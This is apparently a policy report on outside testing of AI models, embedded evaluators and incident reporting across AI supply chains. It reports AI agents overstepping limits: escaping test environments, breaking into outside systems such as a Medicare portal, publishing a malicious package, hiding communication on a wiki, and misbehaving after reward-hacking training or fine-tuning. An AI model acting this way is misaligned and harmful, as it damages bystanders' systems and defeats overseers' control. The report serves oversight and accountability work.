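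A fictional company name that matches no website in January may match one in June, so Irregular wants to revalidate each scenario before every run.

These checks take time, but Irregular's customers typically give it only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations on several models. A developer that asks for lengthy escape tests but still wants results in two days would be repeating the mistake of the manufacturers who limited working hours and then placed urgent orders. It would be better to let the evaluator postpone the start whenever a check fails.

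An evaluation on a sealed network also needs a clear prompt. Anthropic now wants evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model may treat everything it finds as part of the exercise, but an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supports this advice. The institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its prompt listed the networks they could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved a model from another company. Configuring a connection correctly therefore does not prevent such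 events if nobody has told the agents what the connection is for.

The institute's security monitoring did detect unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring is harder in cyberattack tests because the model is supposed to attack. Irregular says existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions as suspicious, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a monitor had caught all six of Anthropic's bad runs but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, reviewers would have had about 1,410 false alarms to read. Anthropic therefore recommends giving the monitor the exact scope of the exercise, so that it can ignore permitted attacks and stop any run that goes beyond that scope.

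Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Irregular had cut off all internet access in its tests until it had a new way to contain the models. This is the safest choice for outsiders, but it could lead evaluators to underestimate models that would do better with online tools. Irregular will therefore presumably want to restore some access eventually.

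A column in SC Media proposes a remedy for errors that nobody notices at the time. For each run, the evaluator would keep a dated record of:

- the version of the test environment and its actual network settings
- the list of targets
- the model and the safeguards in force
- whether the run shared equipment with other customers
- where to find the retained evidence

The contract would require the evaluator to tell a customer about any serious defect in an environment that the customer's tests had used, even if someone else's test revealed the defect. The customer could then ask which of its past runs were affected.

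Suppose the transcription app's developer buys a security test in March, and in June the evaluator discovers that version 14 of its environment was faulty. If the evaluator kept good records, it can search for version 14 and tell the developer within minutes whether the March test was affected. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct old settings from logs that it may already have deleted. According to the column, large AI developers usually get such answers through their close relationships with evaluators, whereas a small customer needs a contract clause that entitles it to them. That seems correct, and the clause should cost little if the evaluator keeps the records for all its customers.

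### When an upstream test still holds

Most downstream firms can't test a model for rare and dangerous behaviour. If they had to repeat every test that the developer or its evaluators ran, few could build anything. But an upstream result applies to a particular version of a model with particular safeguards, tools and tasks, so a downstream firm can rely on it only as far as those match its own product.

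Even the first two conditions can be hard to establish. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute took six hours of expert work to find a general jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. A firm that read only the institute's findings would have learned about a different version from the one on sale.

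The scope of an outside test may also be narrower than its title suggests. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but stated that its summary did not cover alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour follows the goals and limits its developer intended. An app developer therefore could not use the summary as evidence that the model will report its own errors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

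**Fine-tuning.** Further training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for harming people, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

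In a larger experiment in 2026, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The model misbehaved less before this training.

Both teams chose their training material because it was bad, so hospital records are much less likely to have such effects. The experiments still show that a good upstream result can stop being true after a modest amount of training, without anyone intending it. The app developer should at least repeat tests of honesty and refusals after fine-tuning, and check that the model doesn't reveal the records it learned from.

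**Tools and surrounding software.** In the Irregular incidents, models with an open route to the internet did damage they could not have done without one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such tests are weak evidence about an agent that can send emails or edit files.

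The software around a model can also make it safer. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the production version of ChatGPT. A firm that runs the same model in its own software can't assume it will get the same reduction.

For the transcription app, the division of testing might look like this:

| Change to the product | Upstream tests that remain useful | Tests for the app developer |
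|---|---|---|
| None, with the developer's filters still on | Dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse | Accuracy on the hospitals' recordings |
| Fine-tuning on hospital records | Dangerous abilities, unless the new data teach them | Refusals, honesty and leaks of patients' data |
| Permission to edit patients' records | General knowledge and language | Wrong edits, hidden instructions and actions beyond the task |
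| Suggesting doses as well as writing summaries | Dangerous abilities | Errors in doses, with clinicians reviewing them |

A small firm can run useful tests without matching the developer's scale. If a model gets drug names wrong in 1 per cent of transcripts, the chance that 300 transcripts are all correct is about 5 per cent, so 300 clean results are decent evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. But an event as rare as Anthropic's six break-ins would have had only about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in 300 runs. Downstream firms should therefore test for the common errors in their own use and depend on upstream tests for rare disasters. Fine-tuning can invalidate those upstream results, which a small firm is least able to reproduce. The best solution may be for the model's developer to run its own tests on the fine-tuned version, at least when it already hosts that version.

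Small updates don't always require repeating the full evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators and suggests that the lightest may suit a minor update to an existing model. But a developer may call an update minor before anyone has tested it. Running a short, fixed set of tests on every version would help show whether the label is right.

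### The European threshold for modified models

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The firm's duties cover only the modification. For example, it has to document its changes and new training data, but not the original training. If the original model poses systemic risk, the firm also takes on the stricter duties for such models, including evaluation.

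When a firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original developer used, it compares its own computing with one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ if it does not.

Very few downstream firms will come close to these figures. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the customer has used about a millionth of the amount that would make it a provider. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset was about this size. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

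The threshold is easy to apply, and it spares small firms from documenting a model they hardly changed. But it is nearly useless as a guide to when someone should test the model again. A small amount of training can alter a model's behaviour, while a large amount may only teach it another language. Adding a tool can also alter behaviour, and it requires no training.

Other European rules cover some of these cases. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, regardless of how much computing power the firm uses. For example, this would apply to a company that turned a general chatbot into software for ranking job applicants. The rule will matter more once the duties for high-risk systems apply.

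### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside evaluator that sees only a finished model may not know which tests the developer ran or how training shaped its behaviour. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Both companies have also committed to outside assessment under the White House Accord.

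Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

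OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms vary a great deal between evaluators:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope, and needs approval to publish |
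| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

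(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results.)

OpenAI's critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

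Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo has better terms for publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to attest.

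That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes interviews much less useful for finding things that managers would rather not confirm. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test before a release. If the test records are outside the agreed access and OpenAI declines to attest, readers learn only that Apollo could not use some information. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's work may be the most useful of the four to a downstream firm deciding whether to trust OpenAI's tests, since it examines whether those tests are any good.

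Outside researchers need time as well as access. Mother Jones reports that those who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left a good deal of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

### Payment and other business with the developer

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. One condition was that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, as quoted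 in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture has such business with Anthropic. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture could lose work unrelated to evaluation if it reported that Claude was unsafe. Anthropic's conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include financial and operational independence, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets them.

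Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm knows how companies use AI. Accenture also has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, and it plans to do similar work for other developers. These advantages help with tests of ordinary business use, but they matter much less for deciding whether Anthropic has kept its safety promises. For that, readers mainly need to trust that the evaluator would publish bad news.

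Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat pollution audits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or what they may see.

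METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments and no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs developers' permission to enter, which gives them some power over it even without a fee. Strong publication rights reduce this problem, because a company that expelled METR after an unfavorable report would have to explain why.

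METR now works inside both companies, so one evaluator's blind spots could again affect several developers. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic can't share its findings even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects secrets but makes it harder for METR to apply what it learns at one developer to its work at another.

### Could smaller developers get the same scrutiny?

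Smaller developers could not all have their own METR team. If each of the 36 large-model developers in Cen and colleagues' study wanted six embedded evaluators, they would need 216 people with rare skills, not counting the thousands of downstream firms. Evaluators also have more reason to study the companies with the most capable models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that even the Illinois law requiring outside audits from 2028 applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

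Developers that publish their models' weights can get some outside scrutiny without arranging it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from DeepSeek and Qwen that were done without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can test such a model thoroughly, but they can't interview its engineers or see what went wrong in training.

A permanent team would be excessive for a company that adapts someone else's model. The maker of the transcription app needs someone to check its tests on recordings and drug names, perhaps for a week before a major release. A narrow review, like SecureBio's work on one chapter of a risk report, is more realistic. Several app developers could share an evaluator and split the cost of building the tests, as long as each can find out later whether a fault affected its own runs.

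Some technical work could make outside testing easier to arrange. MINT Research describes a pilot between Google DeepMind and AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. If such a system became a standard service, an evaluator could test many companies' models without negotiating confidentiality from scratch with each one. It would still need people to design the tests and judge the answers, and such people are in short supply.

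## Reporting incidents when several companies are involved

Claude broke into outside organisations during tests run with Irregular. The open internet connection was in Irregular's environment, Anthropic discovered the break-ins, and the companies harmed had no part in the tests. An incident in an AI supply chain can easily involve four separate organisations: one that makes the mistake, one that notices it, one with a legal duty to report it, and one that suffers the harm. If a single company fills all four roles, a law can simply give it a reporting deadline. When the roles are split, the company that holds the evidence may have no duty to share it, and the company with the duty to report may not know about the incident.

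A reporting clock is the time a company has to report an incident after learning of it, often 72 hours. Every company involved can meet its deadline while the victim waits months to be told, because the clock usually starts only when somebody discovers the incident, and the report may go to an official who has no duty to tell the victim.

### Who heard what in the Irregular case

Anthropic published most of the dates, and Irregular added its own account once its customers had commented in public.

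| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest break-ins happen |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own test records, finds signs that Claude reached the internet, and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations, but reaches only two |
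| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| Weeks later | Irregular publishes its account |

Even if the earliest break-in happened as late as April 30, 84 days passed before Anthropic began to look, and another four passed before the first notices went out. Cutting a 72-hour reporting deadline to 24 hours would have saved at most two days.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they could not have raised the alarm. PyPI, the public registry where Claude had published its malicious package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic found out only from its own review.

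Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on the same day, four days after it had stopped its own tests. It may have wanted to be sure of the facts, and two of those days were a weekend. But other developers also used Irregular's environments, and any test they ran during those four days could have gone wrong in the same way. A short warning on 23 July that an environment seemed to be online would have revealed nothing about the victims.

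### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

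Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The delay had four parts.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
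| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It deserves some credit for that review, especially as the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to defend. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, and OpenAI could have sent a short report then and the details later.

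The email, which described a "security vulnerability", went to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, that same day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox. But Services Australia is also partly to blame for the news taking nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting rule should name an address that someone watches all day and give the recipient a deadline for passing the report on.

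Services Australia was not a customer or supplier of OpenAI, so no contract could have required OpenAI to notify it. The same was true of a German wiki site that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about that incident for weeks. On 5 September, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (MLex, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to publish a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks without telling Australia.

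### What starts the clock

A deadline of 72 hours means little until the rule defines the event that starts it. In the Medicare case, three possible triggers give very different dates:

- Occurrence: OpenAI would have had to report by 22 June, seven weeks before it knew of the breach.
- Discovery: it would have had to report by 15 August.
- Determination, meaning a formal conclusion that a reportable incident has happened: the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI chose to finish its investigation.

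The occurrence of an incident is the only trigger for reporting that a company cannot delay, but using it punishes companies for not reporting incidents they could not have known about. Most rules therefore require a company to report only once it has some form of knowledge of the incident. Under the strictest standard, actual knowledge, someone at the company must have known about the incident, and obvious signs of it are not enough.

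If the reporting deadline depends on when a company learns of an incident, it favours partners that don't check for incidents. Suppose two data suppliers suffer the same break-in on 1 March. One reads its access logs every week, finds the intruder on 5 March and must report by 8 March. The other never reads its logs and hears about the break-in from a customer in August. Its reporting period starts only then, so it hasn't missed a deadline. If the customer had never called, it would never have had to report the break-in.

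US health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day that a company knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A company that makes a transcription app for American hospitals probably works under that rule already. In principle, the rule stops companies from delaying a report by failing to look for breaches, but someone has to prove afterwards what a diligent company would have seen.

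Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo for New York's RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a reporting period that started when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Under the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the period also starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't delay the start by leaving its investigation open, but it can still avoid learning the facts.

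Partners can limit the delay between an incident and its report by requiring regular log reviews. If a contract makes a supplier review its logs every seven days and report within 72 hours of finding a problem, the longest delay is 7 + 3 = 10 days, provided the review catches the problem. Reviewing every two days would cut that delay by five days, more than any shortening of the 72-hour deadline could.

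The supplier must also keep its logs long enough for them to be available when an incident is discovered. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that evidence of a developing incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it before they learn of the incident. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine in either the Medicare case or the earliest Irregular case.

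### Relay and parallel reporting

In a relay, each company tells the next one up or down the chain, and the last one tells the authority. Suppose a firm that corrects transcripts for the app developer finds that an intruder has copied patients' recordings. If every company has 72 hours to report and uses all of them, the firm tells the app developer after three days, the app developer tells the hospital after six, and the hospital tells the authority after nine, even though every company was on time. Messages can also get lost. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of passing the news on, the authority hears of only 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of incidents.

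Under European data protection law, a company that processes personal data for another must tell its customer of a breach "without undue delay", and the customer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator. European regulators treat the customer as aware of the breach only once the processor has told it, so the 72 hours start then, and the processor has no fixed deadline for telling the customer.

Parallel reporting removes the stages. The company that finds the problem reports directly to the authority and alerts its customer separately. The Pentagon has used this design for years in *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a clause that applies to contractors holding sensitive but unclassified defence information. It works as follows:

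1. A subcontractor at any tier discovers an incident and reviews its systems to see which computers, accounts and data the intruder may have reached.
2. It reports to the Pentagon through a website within 72 hours of discovery.
3. The website gives the report a number, which the subcontractor passes to its customer as soon as practicable. That customer passes it on until it reaches the prime contractor.
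4. The subcontractor keeps copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report, in case the Pentagon wants to examine them.

Under this clause, the authority must receive a report within three days of an incident's discovery, however long the chain of subcontractors is. The prime contractor must also include the clause in its subcontracts, changing only the names of the parties, so that it cannot weaken the reporting duty.

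A prime contractor that receives only a report number learns that something happened, but not whether the intruder is now moving into the contractor's own network. A contract between the firms can require the technical details too, ideally on the same day. A company also needs a special digital certificate before it can file a report, so a small firm without one may spend part of its 72 hours getting it.

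The Pentagon also has an advantage over AI companies because it is the single buyer at the end of every supply chain the clause covers, and it takes reports through one website. A data supplier with AI customers in several countries may not know which authority to tell about a leak, or whether any authority has asked for such reports.

GSA's AI clause relies largely on contractors to pass on information from their suppliers. According to MeriTalk, contractors must report security incidents as soon as possible and no later than 72 hours after discovery, then give daily updates until they resolve the problem. But Legal 500 points out that the model developer may learn of an incident first. Suppose the model developer's standard terms set no deadline for notifying customers, and it discovers an intruder on 1 March but doesn't tell the app developer until 20 March. If the 72 hours start when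 the app developer finds out, a report to GSA on 23 March is on time, even though the model developer discovered the intruder 22 days earlier. The app developer should ask its supplier to notify it within 24 hours of discovering an incident, although it may not have the bargaining power to get this.

### What each rule counts as an incident

Reporting rules for AI companies differ in length, in what triggers a report and in who receives it. The CounselStack edition of California's SB 53, the New York text and the defence clause are short enough to compare directly. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, but the rules for those systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

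| Rule | Clock and trigger | Recipient | Does a supplier's incident count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence clause 252.204-7012 | 72 hours from discovery | The Pentagon | Yes. A subcontractor that the clause covers reports directly |
| GSA AI clause | 72 hours from discovery of a security incident, or from actual knowledge of a material violation | The contracting officer, with a CISA form for security incidents | If it affects a language model used for the contract and may affect government data |
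| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | An office in New York's financial services department | Only if it becomes a critical safety incident involving the developer's own frontier model |
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same limit as in New York |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | The national market surveillance authority | If the provider's system caused the harm, even through a faulty component |
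| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | If the signatory's model was involved, including through another firm's product |

(CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

ALLAI (2025) explains that the European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also gives them five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which can be long after a hospital has noticed the harm. Article 73 seems stricter, because it counts from the day that the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. On a literal reading, if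 a hospital notices a serious incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March, the provider has until 16 March to report it. This would give providers a good reason to make reporting easy for their customers.

The two American state laws impose many duties but define incidents narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds under SB 53: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

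The Medicare breach injured nobody and did little damage, so SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline probably never applied. If it had, OpenAI would have sent its report to an office in California. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the developer or the state to tell the organisation whose systems a model entered. For bystanders, this is the most serious gap in the table, and a shorter deadline would not close it. A simple additional rule would require a developer to notify a system's owner within 72 hours of learning that its model had entered the system without permission, whether or not the event meets the threshold for a report to the state.

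Both state laws let members of the public report incidents. A hospital or an app developer could therefore alert the state without waiting for the model's developer, but it has no duty to do so.

### Several reports of one incident

Under parallel reporting, three companies that each owe reports to four authorities must write up to 12 reports about one incident. The engineers who should be repairing the system may have to help write them.

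GSA's March draft would have required contractors to report confirmed or suspected incidents to CISA, the contracting officer and other contacts, with FedRAMP's procedures prevailing over GSA's in a conflict (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Mondaq, the June draft could have required contractors to report a supplier's incident even if it had no direct effect on government data, and it gave no relief from duplicate reporting. The final clause lets a contractor with a FedRAMP-authorised system reuse a report it has already made under FedRAMP, CISA or other federal rules, provided that the report contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

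This is a sensible form of relief because it spares companies from rewriting reports while still requiring them to give notice. But it helps only companies whose systems have FedRAMP authorisation, which small firms are less likely to have.

California and New York can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that uses this option in New York must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal authority. California's section has no such condition, so its officials might have to ask the federal authority about an incident at a company in their own state.

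Some duplication in reporting is useful. Anthropic and Irregular gave different accounts of how many test scenarios were involved, and an investigator with only one account would not have known about the discrepancy. But the authority needs a way to tell when two reports concern the same event. Irregular complained, in effect, that readers were counting its customers' later disclosures as separate incidents when they had the same underlying cause. A shared number like the Pentagon's would let an official record one cause, several developers and every organisation their models entered.

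### Secrets between a supplier's customers

A supplier that serves competitors often learns from one of them about a danger to the others. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the incidents first, and its contracts presumably limited what it could share. Irregular says it waited to publish its account until after its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. That is a reasonable way to time a blog post, but a supplier should warn its other customers without waiting for public statements.

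A supplier should tell all its customers about a fault without identifying the one who found it. Irregular could have told every customer that a named test environment had been connected to the internet since April, and asked them to stop using it and search their records, without revealing whose model did what. With only a handful of customers, some would guess who had found the fault, but preventing the same thing from happening again matters more.

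Evidence is harder to share than a warning because a full transcript can contain a victim's passwords or show how a secret model reasons. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular recommends that companies agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before an incident occurs. For instance, they could decide that an outside investigator may read the transcripts in full, while other customers receive only the time, the environment's version and the addresses that the model contacted.

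Governments have mostly protected the reporting company's confidentiality. The Pentagon may share incident information with organisations that the information could affect or that can help diagnose the incident, but it must try to leave out details that identify the contractor unless the purpose of sharing requires them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests. Each state will instead publish an anonymous summary once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Confidentiality encourages companies to report frankly, but a yearly summary is too slow to serve as a warning. A fault that a developer reports in February 2027 may not appear in California's summary until 2028, so the states will need a faster way to alert other developers.

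### Whether penalties keep weak partners silent

A company that reports its own mistake may lose the customer it tells. Suppose a small data supplier discovers a leak that nobody else has noticed. If it reports the leak, it will lose a contract worth $200,000. If it says nothing and someone finds out, it will lose the contract and pay $300,000 in damages, for a total of $500,000. When the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, staying silent costs $100,000 on average, so a supplier that thinks only of money will say nothing. It would report the leak if the customer kept the contract during repairs and reporting cost only $50,000. It would also report if the chance of discovery rose to 50 per cent, because staying silent would then cost $250,000 on average.

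Less mature suppliers are likely to have fewer customers and smaller financial reserves, so losing one contract hurts them more. They also have poor logs, so others are less likely to trace a leak to them. A heavy penalty for the incident itself therefore tends to discourage reporting by the partners whose reports would be most useful.

Aviation offers the best evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers for the aviation regulator since 1976, and it removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for what they reported and made failure to report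 an offence. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, said reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

A rise that large is hard to explain by chance, but the launch of the scheme also drew attention to reporting. More reports also do not by themselves prove that flying became safer. The comparison with AI is imperfect too, because a controller fears discipline from an employer or regulator, while a supplier fears losing its customer, and a government cannot order customers to stay.

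Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that companies hide bad news. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later revealed. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6 per cent if the company had withheld it. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to managers withholding the more serious attacks, though investors may also have been punishing concealment. If AI suppliers do the same, a customer who receives reports only of minor incidents cannot conclude that there were no serious ones.

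The defence rules that accompany clause 252.204-7012 address part of this fear by stating that an incident report is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. GSA, by contrast, asks a contractor to report its own material violations to the agency that can end its contract for cause. New York's governor wanted to let reporting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. The current reporting section has no such provision, but it does not prevent a developer from adding the explanation. Making this distinction would be fairer to a company that had relied on a faulty supplier, though it might also encourage companies to blame others in their first reports.

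An Australian government task force is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the view of Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. There is a good case for that, since a human who broke into the portal could expect prosecution. But OpenAI found this breach by searching its own old records, and a company that expects prosecution for whatever it finds has a reason to stop searching. Prosecutors could reduce that risk by treating a prompt report as a strong reason for leniency and a month's silence as a reason for severity.

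Private partners can make a similar bargain. The app developer could promise not to end its data supplier's contract over an incident if the supplier reports it within 72 hours, did not cause it deliberately, and repairs the fault within 30 days. If the app developer learned of the incident from someone else, it could end the contract immediately.

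## Costs and exemptions for smaller developers

Weekly log reviews, outside tests and 72-hour reports all cost money, and much of the cost is about the same for every company. Somebody has to read the rule, write an incident plan and prepare for the assessor, whether the company has five employees or 5,000. If F is this fixed cost, R is yearly revenue and v is the extra cost for each dollar of revenue, compliance takes up the following share of revenue:

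F/R + v

A company with a thousand times the revenue has the same v but only a thousandth of F/R.

The US Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supports small companies, estimates that defence cybersecurity certification can cost a small contractor a total of up to $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor (SBA, 2026). Officials quote this figure more often than any other. It is about 20 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $3 million, and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $3 billion.

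The comparison is slightly unfair, because the larger company has more computers to secure and would pay more in total. But even if it paid ten times as much, the cost would be 0.2 per cent of its revenue. Spread over the three years a certificate lasts, the small company's cost would be 6.7 per cent of revenue a year, which might still be its entire profit.

### Why two official estimates differ

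The Pentagon's own estimates, in the Federal Register (2024), are much lower.

| Cost | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
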